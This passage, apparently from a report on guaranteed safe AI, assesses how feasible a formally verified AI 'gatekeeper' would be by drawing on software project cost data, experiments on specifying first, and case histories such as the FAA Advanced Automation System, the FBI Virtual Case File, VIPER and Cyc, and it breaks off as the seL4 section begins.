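The history of comparable projects might help us estimate how often engineers would succeed at building a gatekeeper, which theory doesn't settle. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

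*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) explains reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a set of past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes and places the new project within it. The set has to be large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new project for a meaningful comparison. The forecaster deliberately ignores the details of the plan, because people who forecast from those details tend to be too optimistic. Flyvbjerg admits that the set is harder to choose for an unfamiliar technology, and guaranteed safe AI is an unfamiliar technology.

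### What IT projects cost

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects that firms and US federal agencies completed between 2002 and 2014, with both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. Overruns and underruns were about equally common, and the median project cost what its sponsors had estimated, but the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8.

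A minority of extreme projects accounts for the difference. Beyond twice the estimate, the probability that a project costs more than x times its estimate falls roughly in proportion to

x⁻¹·³

Each doubling of x multiplies the probability that a project costs at least x times its estimate by about 0.41. Of the projects that cost at least double their estimate, about 41% cost at least four times the estimate, about 41% of those cost at least eight times, and so on. Managers commonly assume a normal distribution, under which that proportion would quickly shrink towards zero.

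Averages of such data are unstable. The worst overrun in the sample was on a small workflow project that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000, and this one project adds 0.06 to the mean of all 4,677. On the fitted curve, a sample ten times as large would have a worst case about six times as bad. This instability may be why the group's published mean overrun rose from 27% for 1,471 projects in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) to 80% in the 2022 sample, though the mix of projects may also have changed.

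*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026), which has the group's latest figures, reports a mean overrun of 73% across 5,360 IT projects. About 18% of them overran by more than half. Rail projects (27%) and hydroelectric dams (37%) do that more often, so IT is unusual mainly in how far its worst projects overrun. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) fits a curve with an infinite mean, whereas the 2022 curve had a finite mean and an infinite variance. Real projects have finite costs because their funding eventually stops. A reserve of 73% is still far too small for the worst projects, although it is more than most need.

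These data probably make the industry look better than it is. Of the 367 firms the researchers approached, 29 took part, and firms that keep good records may also manage projects better. The 2022 sample also leaves out cancelled projects, which is a more serious problem for the present question. A similar dataset of curriculum teams would have left out the 40% that gave up. Low spending isn't always a good sign either. *Overspend?* (2013), on public-sector IT, has a category of "starved" projects that spent 75% less than their budgets.

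The 2022 data also cannot separate "waterfall" projects, whose developers fix the requirements before writing code, from "agile" ones, whose developers build in short rounds and revise the requirements as they go. The overruns therefore cannot show whether starting from a specification makes software projects better or worse.

### Modular projects

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that dependencies between components cause the extreme overruns. They simulated a system of 300 components, in which one component was linked to 25 others and another to 75. In each run, one randomly chosen component overran and passed its overrun along the dependencies. Over 5,000 runs, the distribution of total costs was much like the real one. They chose the pattern of dependencies and allowed a first overrun of up to 280 times, so the simulation shows only that the mechanism is possible. If dependencies do cause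 extreme overruns, a large world model would be at risk, because hundreds of proofs may depend on the same definition, such as that of a safe voltage.

Flyvbjerg's remedy is modularity. A module is a unit whose parts depend strongly on one another and only weakly on anything outside. In *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021), he argues that ventures succeed by repeating modules quickly, and that slow, custom-built ventures usually go wrong. The 2026 paper tests this on 11,011 projects of 23 types. It counts solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines as modular from the start. Those projects overran by 12% on average, and all the others by 54%.

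The test is weaker than it appears from those numbers. No accepted measure of modularity exists, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues admit, so they classified the four types with the lowest overruns as modular and then found that modular projects had lower overruns. Pipelines make up 437 of the 612 modular projects, and their mean overrun of 14% is almost the same as the 15% for roads, which they put in the other group. IT projects make up more than half of that other group, and without them its mean overrun falls from 54% to about 33%.

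Reuse could still plausibly save software projects much of the work of proof, because engineers could prove a component correct once and later projects could rely on its specification. But this depends on how well the component's assumptions match its new surroundings, and a world model of one town's grid may not fit the next town's.

### The Standish figures

Claims that most software projects fail usually trace back to the Chaos reports of the Standish Group, a consultancy. Its first report, in 1994, classed 16% of projects as successful, 53% as "challenged" and 31% as failures, with an average cost overrun of 189%. Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, doubt the overrun figure because later studies by Standish and others found much smaller ones. According to InfoQ, Standish left its 1996 survey unpublished while it investigated why failures had risen to 40%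 and the average overrun had dropped to 142% in two years.

Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, attacked the definitions. Standish counts a project as a success if it finishes on time and on budget with every feature in its original specification. Whether anyone found the software useful doesn't matter. Eveleens and Verhoef applied the definitions to 5,457 forecasts of 1,211 projects, and Eveleens (2009), in slides also called *The rise and fall of the Chaos report figures*, compares three organisations:

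| Projects | What they forecast | Median error of forecasts | Habit | Standish success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 867 | Cost | 233% | Padded its budgets | 67% |
| 140 | Cost | 12% | No clear bias | 59% |
| 121 | Duration | 21% | Too optimistic | 5.8% |

The organisation with by far the worst forecasts had the highest success rate, because an inflated budget is easy to meet. The second organisation's rate drops to 35% when features are counted too. Critics of guaranteed safe AI who cite Standish are therefore relying mostly on differences in how organisations set their budgets. The objection also applies to Flyvbjerg's data, but less strongly. He too measures cost against an estimate, but an inflated estimate can hide a moderate overrun more easily than it can hide a final bill of eight times the budget.

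### Experiments on specifying first

A good test of whether specifying first helps would have many teams build the same system, half of them specifying first and half not. Kwan and Berry's survey of such studies, *Specify First or Build First?*, explains why this is rarely done with large systems. No company wants to pay for a large system twice, so researchers use small problems and, usually, students. Differences in individual ability can then hide the effect of the method. In a 1965 experiment, one programmer was 28 times as effective as another with equal experience.

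Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt ran the best-known comparison in 1984, in which seven student teams each built an interactive version of a cost-estimation model. Four teams had to write a requirements specification and a design first, and the other three had to demonstrate a prototype. The specifying teams spent 584 hours on average and the prototyping teams 325. The prototyping teams' programs were 40% shorter, and instructors rated them easier to use and learn but lower for functionality and robustness.

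Some of the difference in effort comes from team size. The specifying teams had 11 members in all and the prototyping teams 7. Each student spent about 212 hours on a specifying team or 139 on a prototyping team, so the saving from prototyping falls from 45% to 34% when measured per student. The product also suited prototyping, since much of the work was a user interface, and people often don't know what they want from an interface until they have tried one. A gatekeeper needs robustness more than ease of learning, and the specifying teams did better on robustness.

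In the experiment, the specifying teams readily accepted new features because each one only added a sentence to the document, whereas the prototyping teams agreed to add them if they had time. A safety specification meant to record everything a society cares about could easily grow in the same way. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995) later mixed the two approaches and got products at least comparable in quality to those from either alone.

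Boehm's teams wrote prose specifications, so their results apply to requirements documents more than to formal methods. Sobel and Clarkson reported in 2002 that students who used formal methods wrote more correct programs than students who didn't. Berry and Walter Tichy objected that the first group had volunteered to learn formal methods, so they may have been better students. In *Response to "Comments on 'Formal methods application'"* (2003), Sobel and Clarkson answered that their critics had misunderstood parts of the experiment and that its other supposed faults were inherent in research on teaching. That may excuse the design, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the volunteers were better students.

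British Aerospace ran a trial in which professional engineers developed something close to a small gatekeeper, a gateway that directs each message along a secure or an insecure line. One team used conventional methods, while the other also described the security functions in a formal language. The formal team asked the customer about 60 questions and the conventional team about 40. Going by the percentages in Kwan and Berry's survey, about 19 of the formal team's questions concerned the data the gateway would handle, compared with 4 of the conventional team's. The formal work took about 25% more effort. Nobody recorded how many faults each team made, so it isn't clear whether the extra effort was worthwhile. But the questions suggest that writing a formal specification helps people notice what they have left undecided, and so may narrow the specification gap before anyone attempts a proof.

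### Fault counts from real systems

Pfleeger and Hatton studied a much larger product, an information system of about 200,000 lines of C that Praxis built for British air traffic controllers. Its teams used different methods for different parts. During development, the formally specified parts needed 19.6 changes per thousand lines and the informal part 21.0, a difference that was not significant. After delivery, the formal parts needed 0.12 changes per module and the informal part 0.27.

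However, the informal part was the user interface, which customers are especially likely to want changed once they have used it. Most of the formal parts had specifications but no proofs. Only the two developers of the local network used some proofs, and faults in their code were found earlier than in the rest. Pfleeger and Hatton found no compelling quantitative evidence that formal methods alone produce better code.

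The best figures on proof itself in Kwan and Berry come from SHOLIS, an information system on the operating limits of ships' helicopters, which its developers built for the British Ministry of Defence. King and colleagues recorded what each activity found and what it cost:

| Activity | Share of faults found | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the specification | 16% | 2.5% |
| Proofs about the code | 5.25% | 4.5% |
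| Unit tests | 15.75% | 25% |
| Tests of the whole system | 21.5% | 9.5% |

On SHOLIS, proofs about the specification found 0.54 faults per day of work, nine times the rate of unit tests. The comparison isn't quite fair, because earlier methods can find the easy faults and leave the hard ones to later methods. Whole-system tests found more faults than both kinds of proof together, and most of those faults came from errors in the requirements, so SHOLIS had a measurable specification gap. A guaranteed safe AI project may well have one too, and not all of its worst errors would show up in a harmless test.

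Other data show that projects with more early study of the problem tended to have smaller cost overruns. Among 25 NASA projects, those that spent around 4% of their development cost on preliminary study overran by as much as 165%, while one that spent 23% overran by about 20%. Early study may prevent mistakes, but it may also just produce a more realistic estimate, which reduces the overrun without making the project cheaper. Early study can also include building prototypes. MacCormack, Kemerer and colleagues (2003) examined eight practices in 29 projects and found that more complete requirements specifications were associated with higher productivity. That association disappeared after they controlled for other practices, but early prototypes were still associated with higher productivity and fewer defects.

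A project labelled "specification-first" may not have been carried out that way. Zelkowitz (1988) analysed 13 projects at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and found that the waterfall model was not a very realistic description of how the work had gone. A statistical comparison that relies on projects' official methods may therefore partly reflect differences in how the work was documented rather than how it was done.

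### Surveys of formal-methods users

Surveys can cover projects that would be too expensive to run as experiments. Woodcock and colleagues (2009) surveyed practice and experience with formal verification, with an emphasis on industry, and Garavel and colleagues (2020) surveyed experts' views on formal methods. A newer review, *Formal Methods in Industry* (Lecomte, Leuschel and colleagues, 2024), reports that companies apply formal methods widely, from requirements gathering onwards. This is good evidence that formal methods have a place outside universities.

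A survey of formal methods users is poor evidence of a success rate, because the people who know most about formal methods are those who chose them and kept using them. Suppose 100 companies try formal methods and 40 succeed. If 60% of the successful companies answer a questionnaire but only 5% of the others do, the survey receives 24 reports of success and 3 of failure. The apparent success rate is then 89%, more than twice the true one. Nobody can correct for this, because the real response rates are unknown. Expert opinion has a similar limitation, because people who think a method is useless rarely become experts in it.

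### Which class for guaranteed safe AI?

Suppose a grid operator budgets $100 million for a gatekeeper. The 2026 data allow several forecasts:

| Reference class | Projects | Average outcome on a $100 million budget | Chance of exceeding $150 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transmission | 50 | $108 million | 4% |
| Defence | 115 | $152 million | 20% |
| Aerospace | 97 | $160 million | 42% |
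| IT | 5,360 | $173 million | 18% |

A gatekeeper is software, so IT projects are a better reference class for it than power-line construction. But most IT projects have no formal specification, and aerospace engineers are more used to proving that a design is safe. Using aerospace instead of IT raises the estimated chance of a large overrun from 18% to 42%. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes choosing the class as both art and science, and for a gatekeeper the choice depends mostly on judgment.

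Forecasting cost also misses the dispute, which is about whether anyone can finish such a system and whether its guarantee would hold in use. A dataset of completed projects cannot show either. A better reference class would contain every serious attempt to build software with a formal specification and a machine-checked proof, including the abandoned ones, but it would be small. If it contained five projects and all had succeeded, a true success rate as low as 55% would still be consistent with that record at the usual 95% confidence level. Each unreported abandoned project would lower that figure further.

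Managers often say their projects are too new to compare with others, and advocates of guaranteed safe AI might say the same. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025) asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate how unique their project was from 1 to 10. Each extra point was associated with 5 more percentage points of cost overrun. The researchers then checked the 59 projects that scored 7 or more against a larger database, and found a similar earlier project in the same organisation or industry for each. However, their standard for similarity is so generous that nothing could count as unique. They even treat the telegraph as a forerunner of text messaging.

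For a project with no close match, Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest dividing it into parts that do have close matches. A grid gatekeeper's proof could be compared with earlier verified software, its monitor with industrial control systems, its world model with engineering simulations and its specification with requirements projects. This is a sensible way to find the riskiest part, but each part can look safer than the whole project. If each of the four had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance that all would succeed is only 41%. That calculation also leaves out the work of fitting the parts together, and the simulation of 300 components suggests that extreme overruns start in the connections between components.

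Another option is to treat a known class as a minimum. In 2004 a Swedish official had to estimate the cost of dismantling nuclear power plants and storing their waste, which no country had yet done on that scale. He proposed using the overruns of transport projects as the minimum. In the 2026 data, this was about right for nuclear decommissioning, which has a mean overrun of 34% compared with 39% for rail, but nuclear storage is far above it at 233%. Bounded gatekeepers could provide a similar minimum for a general one, but it wouldn't show how much harder the general one would be.

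*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that adjusting a forecast can bring back the original bias, and recommends doing so only where strong evidence shows that a project differs from its predecessors. Supporters of provably safe AI will want to adjust forecasts upwards because AI can now write proofs. AI provers could meet that standard for the cost of proof, but they would not justify the same adjustment for errors in the requirements, which caused most of the faults found by the whole-system tests of SHOLIS.

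Earlier verified programs are a close match for a verified component, but the sample is small and probably biased. No single reference class covers a grid gatekeeper's software, physical model and specification together. For a gatekeeper that must judge any action in the open world, the closest comparison is perhaps the missile-defence software of the 1980s, but that is a single system that nobody built, so it can't be used to estimate a success rate.

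## Case reports of failure: from air traffic control to provably secure operating systems

No statistics cover projects much like a gatekeeper, so evidence about how one might fail has to come from individual cases. Government auditors with access to the contracts and staff have described several in detail. People remember these projects because they failed, so the cases can't show how often such projects fail, but they can show which part failed. The specification may have been wrong or unfinished, the engineers may have been unable to build what it described, the managers may have lost control, or the finished product may have found no buyers. A case supports critics of specification-first development only if specifying early caused the failure.

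### The Advanced Automation System

In the early 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided to replace its air traffic controllers' computers and workstations. The replacement, the Advanced Automation System, would serve airport towers, the terminal facilities that handle traffic near airports, and the en-route centres that handle it in between. It also had to support the FAA's plan to merge more than 200 centres and terminal facilities into 23 sites.

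IBM and Hughes Aircraft competed on the design from 1984 to 1988, and IBM won the contract to build the system. The competition cost the FAA at least $500 million. The FAA expected both companies to analyze the requirements thoroughly during those years, but it let them start major design reviews before they had finished, according to *Air Traffic Control* (1990), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. IBM's analysis did not address some requirements, including the electronic display of flight plans and charts. The FAA still signed the contract and added no time to the schedule for the missing work.

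IBM started work in November 1988. Within a year the first large component, new workstations for the en-route centres, was 13 months behind schedule, and the FAA and IBM had about 135 open questions about its requirements. By April 1990 about 45 remained open, but the FAA had begun to add requirements, such as the ability to switch over one sector of airspace at a time. IBM officials told the auditors that they had considered the schedule unrealistic when they accepted it. FAA officials blamed IBM's performance and said that IBM had raised no objection at the time.

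GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1992) attributes most of the cost growth since the contract to changing requirements. SEBoK's *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Advanced Automation System (AAS)*, a case study in an online systems engineering handbook, counts over 500 changes to the workstation requirements in 1990 alone. It adds that these changes forced programmers to rewrite 150,000 lines of code, at a cost of $242 million. That figure looks doubtful, because GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1991) gives $242 million as the combined effect of all 63 contract modifications.

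Robert Britcher, who worked on the project, thought that the new 20-inch colour display was a large part of the cause. His account, quoted in *The worst software project failure ever* (2007), describes thousands of labour-months spent on colours, fonts and overlapping windows, until "requirements became synonymous with preferences". A former consultant to Hughes, in a message that Harbaugh quoted in an online newsgroup, said the flood of changes began in 1990, when the FAA belatedly asked controllers about the design. The consultant also remembered warning the FAA in the 1980s that its requirements were inadequate. Hughes had lost the bid, so the consultant was not a neutral witness, but GAO had found the same weakness.

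Some of the requirements were clear but still hard to meet. The system was allowed to malfunction for no more than three seconds a year. In *Air Traffic Control*, a later GAO testimony, Dillingham (1998) compares this with the limit of two hours a year that the FAA applied to its existing equipment. The FAA was therefore asking for a 2,400-fold improvement, and it relaxed the limit to five minutes when it restructured the project. Of these requirements, the three-second limit is the closest to the ε of a guaranteed safe AI specification, because it is precise, checkable and takes one line to write.

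GAO also noted that IBM's performance models might not match the real system. IBM's evidence that the workstations would respond fast enough came from these models. On an earlier Navy system, the first version of a communications network had run at a sixth of the speed its model predicted.

Li (1994), in *Advanced Automation System*, told Congress that the workstation software had a "volatility" of about 100%, meaning that to meet the requirements IBM had to add, change or delete about as much code as the whole program contained. About 2,100 problem reports were open. Li named three causes: an over-ambitious plan, poor oversight of IBM, and an FAA that kept changing its requirements or failing to settle them. Li rejected two explanations given by people who wanted to hand air traffic control to a separate corporation: a lack of money and the government's purchasing rules.

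By the time the FAA restructured the project in 1994, the estimated cost had risen from $2.5 billion to as much as $7.6 billion, and the completion date had slipped from 1996 to as late as 2003. The FAA had spent $2.6 billion, of which Dillingham counts $1.5 billion as wasted. It salvaged about $1.1 billion worth of laboratories, hardware and software, and one of the five segments was already working in all the en-route centres, so the popular story that nobody ever used any of the code is wrong.

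The first failure was in the specification, since IBM began programming from unfinished requirements. Management then failed to notice how little progress IBM was making. The software would have been hard to build in any case, because it had to respond within seconds and recover from faults without losing data.

### The Virtual Case File

In June 2001 the FBI hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to put a web interface on its old case-records system and related applications. After the attacks of 11 September, the FBI decided that its agents needed a completely new system, which it called the Virtual Case File. Agents and SAIC engineers met between January and June 2002 to work out what it should do, and these meetings led to an 800-page requirements document. The contract therefore came before the specification. Goldstein (2005), in *Who Killed the Virtual Case File?*,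 reports that the contract also had no formal criteria for accepting or rejecting the finished software.

SAIC had promised the first version for December 2003, six months earlier than originally planned. To save time, it split its developers into eight teams that worked on different parts in parallel. Goldstein writes that SAIC later found the parts too difficult to combine. SAIC delivered on time, but the FBI refused the software because it did not work as a complete system. The FBI listed 17 problems, which SAIC had corrected by March 2004, but security and record-keeping still needed a lot of work.

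Outside engineers found 37 basic design flaws. For example, one server's backup was directly below it, so a drink spilled on the server could disable both. The FBI ended the project in March 2005, according to the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Pre-Acquisition Planning* (2006). The project had cost about $170 million, including $105 million for unusable code.

Two official reviews disagreed about the cause. *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization* (2005), by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, lists "poorly defined and slowly evolving design requirements" first among eight causes. One project manager told the auditors that the scope of the wider modernisation programme had grown by about 80%. Fifteen key managers had come and gone since November 2001, including five permanent or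 acting chief information officers. The Inspector General advised the FBI to freeze the critical requirements before signing another contract.

The National Research Council, in *A Review of the FBI's Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Program* (2004), had given almost the opposite advice a year earlier. Its committee objected to the FBI writing "rigid specifications" in advance, because it thought even very experienced developers could not foresee all the requirements. It wanted the FBI to try prototypes on real users. The committee also found that the FBI had set aside less than 10% of the schedule for testing, compared with the usual 35% to 50%. The FBI intended to switch the whole bureau to the new system at once, with no plan for returning to the old one.

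The two diagnoses are compatible, because a document can bind a contractor to 800 pages of detail and still leave out what agents need. The two remedies are harder to combine, because engineers may have to redo their proofs each time a trial with users changes the requirements. But the committee added that prototypes are best for finding out what users want, and less useful for showing how reliable a large system will be. That suggests using early trials to settle the content of a specification, and doing the proofs once it is stable.

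Specification, construction and management all failed here, and we cannot tell from the reviews how the project would have fared if only one of them had failed.

### The National Programme for IT in the NHS

England's programme was even larger. It began in 2002 as an £11.4 billion plan to change how the health service used information, centred on electronic patient records. Each patient would have a detailed record available to local doctors and hospitals, and a summary that staff anywhere in England could read. The records systems were due by 2007, with every function working by 2010.

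The National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2008) found that this timetable had been unachievable, although the original vision still appeared feasible. The office's 2011 report of the same name put government spending on the programme at about £6.4 billion by March 2011. According to Public Finance's *Delayed NHS electronic records ‘not value for money’*, the auditors concluded that the £2.7 billion already spent on detailed records had not been good value, and they saw no reason to expect better from the £4.3 billion still to be spent.

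According to UK Parliament's *NHS IT report*, a parliamentary committee blamed weak management and worried that the official responsible for the programme had too many other duties. The Department of Health agreed that "the original vision was flawed" and said it was moving decisions to local level, in a statement reproduced in Collins's *Summary of today’s National Audit Office report on £11.4bn NHS IT scheme*. If the Department was right, the specification failed at the highest level because it applied one national approach to organisations with different needs. Proving that the software matched the national plan would not have corrected that error.

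### The Provably Secure Operating System and the VAX security kernel

None of these projects had a specification that a machine could check. In 1973, researchers at SRI International set out to write one for a whole operating system, the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS), and the project ran until 1983. PSOS controls access through capabilities, which are tokens that each identify an object, such as a file, and determine what the holder may do with it. The hardware tags the places in memory that contain capabilities, so a program can pass one on but cannot forge one.

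*The foundations of a provably secure operating system (PSOS)* (Feiertag and Neumann, 1979) describes a system designed from formally stated requirements as a hierarchy of modules, each with a formal specification. In principle, engineers could then prove each module correct by assuming the modules beneath it were correct. Neumann recounts that by 1980 the project's final report contained specifications for many of the basic hardware and operating-system layers and some sample applications, all written in a language called SPECIAL.

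SRI never built the full PSOS, and nobody proved it secure. No customer was waiting for it, but if the project counts as a failure, it failed during construction. Part of the difficulty was probably the hardware the design called for. In *Capabilities Revisited*, Neumann and Watson (2010) note that general-purpose computers have made relatively little use of capabilities, and announce a new attempt to build a complete layered system around them. The PSOS design outlived the project, and Neumann and Feiertag (2003) could still assess its relevance in *PSOS Revisited* 30 years after they began, but its quality did not lead anyone to build it. In *It's time for truly secure operating systems*, Heiser writes that half a century after PSOS there is still no provably secure operating system, although researchers have since verified a complete kernel.

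The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation chose a design that required less change from its customers. Its VAX security kernel was a virtual-machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several, each with its own operating system. Customers could therefore keep using Digital's standard operating systems, VMS and ULTRIX-32, and the applications that ran on them. The kernel only had to keep the virtual machines apart and control what they shared, so it had much less to do than a full operating system.

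*A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, describes the kernel they designed for A1, the highest class in the US government's security criteria. A1 required a formal specification of the system's top level and evidence that this specification agreed with a formal model of the security policy. Developers could argue informally that the code matched the specification, so even a perfect A1 system's trusted base included most of its code.

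Digital built the kernel but cancelled it before sale. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) includes the cancellation among the project's lessons, along with the benefits of layering and the effects of verification and of keeping the kernel small. The formal specification did not stop Digital's engineers from building a working kernel, and the project ended with a product decision. This is a different warning for guaranteed safe AI from the FAA's. A company may finish a high-assurance system and still decide not to sell it, leaving its intended users no safer.

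### VIPER

W. J. Cullyer, C. Pygott and J. Kershaw designed VIPER, a 32-bit microprocessor for safety-critical uses, at the British defence ministry's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment. They intended from the start that others should be able to verify it, so they described it at several levels, from a formal account of what each instruction does down to a list of gates and their connections. A complete verification would prove that each level correctly implements the one above it.

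Avra Cohn, a researcher at Cambridge, did the main proofs. *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* (Cohn, 1987) reports a machine-generated proof that the top two levels are equivalent. Cohn's second report analyses the next level, which describes the processor as a set of connected blocks. It includes a section on the limits of the word "verification" and warns against using the term carelessly.

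VIPER was the first microprocessor on the market with a design that its promoters said they had proved correct. Brock and Hunt (1991) acknowledged the great effort that had gone into the chip, but found too little evidence that anyone had proved that the gate-level design implemented the top-level specification. The chip's developers conceded part of this in *The Formal Specification and Partial Verification of VIPER*, writing that the proof was incomplete in several areas related to computer arithmetic, and that their confidence in the implementation came from informal argument, simulation and tests of actual chips. They also accepted James Fetzer's point that no one can strictly prove a physical device correct.

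The dispute mixed two questions. Fetzer's question would remain even if Cohn had completed every proof. The other was whether the proofs extended down to the gates, and they did not. Proofs about the upper levels are useful because they can reveal design mistakes before anyone makes a chip. But a buyer who hears "proved correct" will probably assume that the proofs cover the gates as well.

VIPER's specification may have been sound and the chips may have worked, but the proof remained unfinished, and the chip's promoters overstated what had been proved. A similar misunderstanding could easily arise with an AI system that has a proof for its gatekeeper but only tests for its world model. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn used VIPER to discuss the scope and limits of formal proof, and credited the chip's designers with planning for verification from the beginning.

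### Cyc

The most ambitious proposals for guaranteed safe AI require a formal model of the everyday world. Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984, is the nearest thing anyone has built by hand. Lenat wanted to give computers common sense by writing it down in logic. He predicted that once the system contained enough knowledge, it would learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments.

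Lenat (1995) gives examples of the facts his team wrote. People can't eat while asleep. A person's nose is "usually" visible, but their heart isn't. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias omit such facts because every reader knows them, so the team had to think of them and enter them by hand.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice as much. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a history by Yuxi Liu that puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Lenat's higher estimate of the labour was about right, but Cyc ended up with some 60 times as many assertions as his higher estimate of the rules, though the two units are not quite the same. Even so, the breakthrough that Lenat kept predicting did not come,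 and Liu concludes that the project failed.

Cyc's makers, by contrast, say in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) that it can reason in a very expressive logic in real time, and that people can audit every step of an argument and the origin of each fact it uses. They propose combining it with language models. Cyc also found some paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for banks and financial firms that flagged a possible case of insider dealing. Cyc inferred that two people knew each other because an organisational chart showed they had sat next to each other years before.

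Outside the company, *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls Cyc's reception "lukewarm" and suggests that its closed, proprietary design may be one reason. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it. Gary Marcus, Lenat's co-author, concedes in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that Cyc won't simply replace language models, but argues that someone still has to solve the problem Cyc addressed.

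The insider-dealing example also shows that Cyc's knowledge falls far short of a world model that could support a safety proof. Most people who sit together at work know each other, so the inference gave investigators a good lead. But a proof can't rely on a generalization that has exceptions, and a sound over-approximation would have to allow that any two employees might know each other, which would make everyone a suspect. Similarly, Lenat's statement that people's noses are usually visible is good enough for common-sense reasoning, but a verifier would need to know how often they aren't.

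Language models could now write assertions far faster than Lenat's staff, who spent an average of about seven minutes on each, but people would still have to check them. Reading 30 million assertions at one minute each would take nearly 280 person-years, not including any check on how they combine.

Cyc's troubles therefore began with its specification. Lenat could say what the system should eventually be able to do, but he had no test for whether its knowledge was complete. His team kept the project going for decades and built an enormous knowledge base that worked for some purposes. Cyc had limited commercial success, and its closed design may have kept other researchers from building on it. An incomplete model would matter more for a gatekeeper in the open world than it did for Cyc's customers, because the missing fact might be what makes an action dangerous.

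### Was specifying first the cause?

The FAA and the FBI both intended to settle the requirements early, but neither had done so when it signed the contract. IBM began work with its analysis incomplete, and SAIC won its contract for a different product. Supporters of specification-first methods can fairly say that these projects didn't follow the method, but critics can rightly point out that the FAA spent four years and at least $500 million on a design competition and still did not have settled requirements. If large organisations rarely finish a specification, a method that depends on a finished one is risky, even if it would work when followed.

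The FAA's next attempt allows a rough comparison. In 1994 it gave up some of the most demanding requirements:

| Subject | Advanced Automation System | Successor projects |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunctions | At most 3 seconds a year | At most 5 minutes a year |
| Flight data | Electronic strips | Paper strips, as before |
| If a site fails | The other 22 sites take over its traffic | The site has its own backup |
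| Training | A full replica of the control room | No full replica |
| Replay of recorded flights | Up to ten times normal speed | Normal speed |

One successor, the Display System Replacement, gave the en-route centres new workstations similar to the existing ones. Lockheed Martin built it, having acquired the business that was once IBM's. In March 1998, seven months before the first centre was due to start using it, Dillingham found it within budget and on schedule. The FAA had still decided in advance what it wanted, but it wanted much less, and controllers already knew the old workstations. The comparison is imperfect because the new project could use equipment and code from the old one.

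The FAA's other main successor project, for terminal facilities, did worse. Its first version only had to provide the functions of the existing equipment, but Dillingham expected it to be at least six months late. The software was 50% larger than first estimated, and programmers were each writing 130 lines a month instead of the planned 240. When controllers saw the equipment, they raised 98 concerns, including a menu that covered the positions of aircraft. Evidently, even a project with modest requirements needs to show users the system early.

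Late integration and late testing may also explain these failures. IBM postponed or narrowed the early demonstrations that should have exposed problems, SAIC's eight teams had trouble combining their work, and the FBI left little time for testing. Specifying first doesn't itself cause these faults, since a project can do so and still combine and test its parts early. But a long document can make it easier to put off that work, because everyone can point to finished pages as progress. Baseline reports that most experts, with hindsight, would have replaced the air traffic system gradually instead of all at once.

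Formal interfaces might have helped SAIC, since a machine could have checked whether the eight parts fitted together before anyone wrote the code. They would have helped the FAA less, because it had not decided what controllers should see on their screens. Formal work might have revealed the undecided questions sooner, as it did in the British Aerospace trial, but the FAA and IBM already had a list of 135 such questions and were slow to answer them.

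PSOS, the VAX kernel and VIPER offer the critics less support than the famous failures do. All three began with formal specifications and ran into trouble later, in building the system, selling it or finishing the proof. Nothing in their histories suggests that a prototype-first approach would have solved those problems. Three projects are too few for a general rule, though, and all had a narrower task than deciding what counts as harm. A specification of "harm" would also have to hold up under disputes like the FAA's internal one over its screens, in which even the system's intended users did not know what they wanted until they saw it.

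## Case reports of success: seL4, CompCert and Paris Métro line 14

PSOS never got beyond its specifications, and the proofs about VIPER did not reach the gate level. By contrast, the seL4 kernel, the CompCert compiler and the safety software of a driverless metro line in Paris each have a formal specification, a completed proof and real users. People remember them because they worked, so they are no fairer a sample than the failures. But their builders published a good deal about their methods, including which parts they left unproved.

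### Building seL4

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware, so any mistake in it can do unlimited damage. In a microkernel, this part is very small, and ordinary programs do the rest of the work, including controlling disks and network cards. seL4 is a microkernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. A group at the Australian research institute NICTA and the University of New South Wales designed and verified it between 2005 and 2009.

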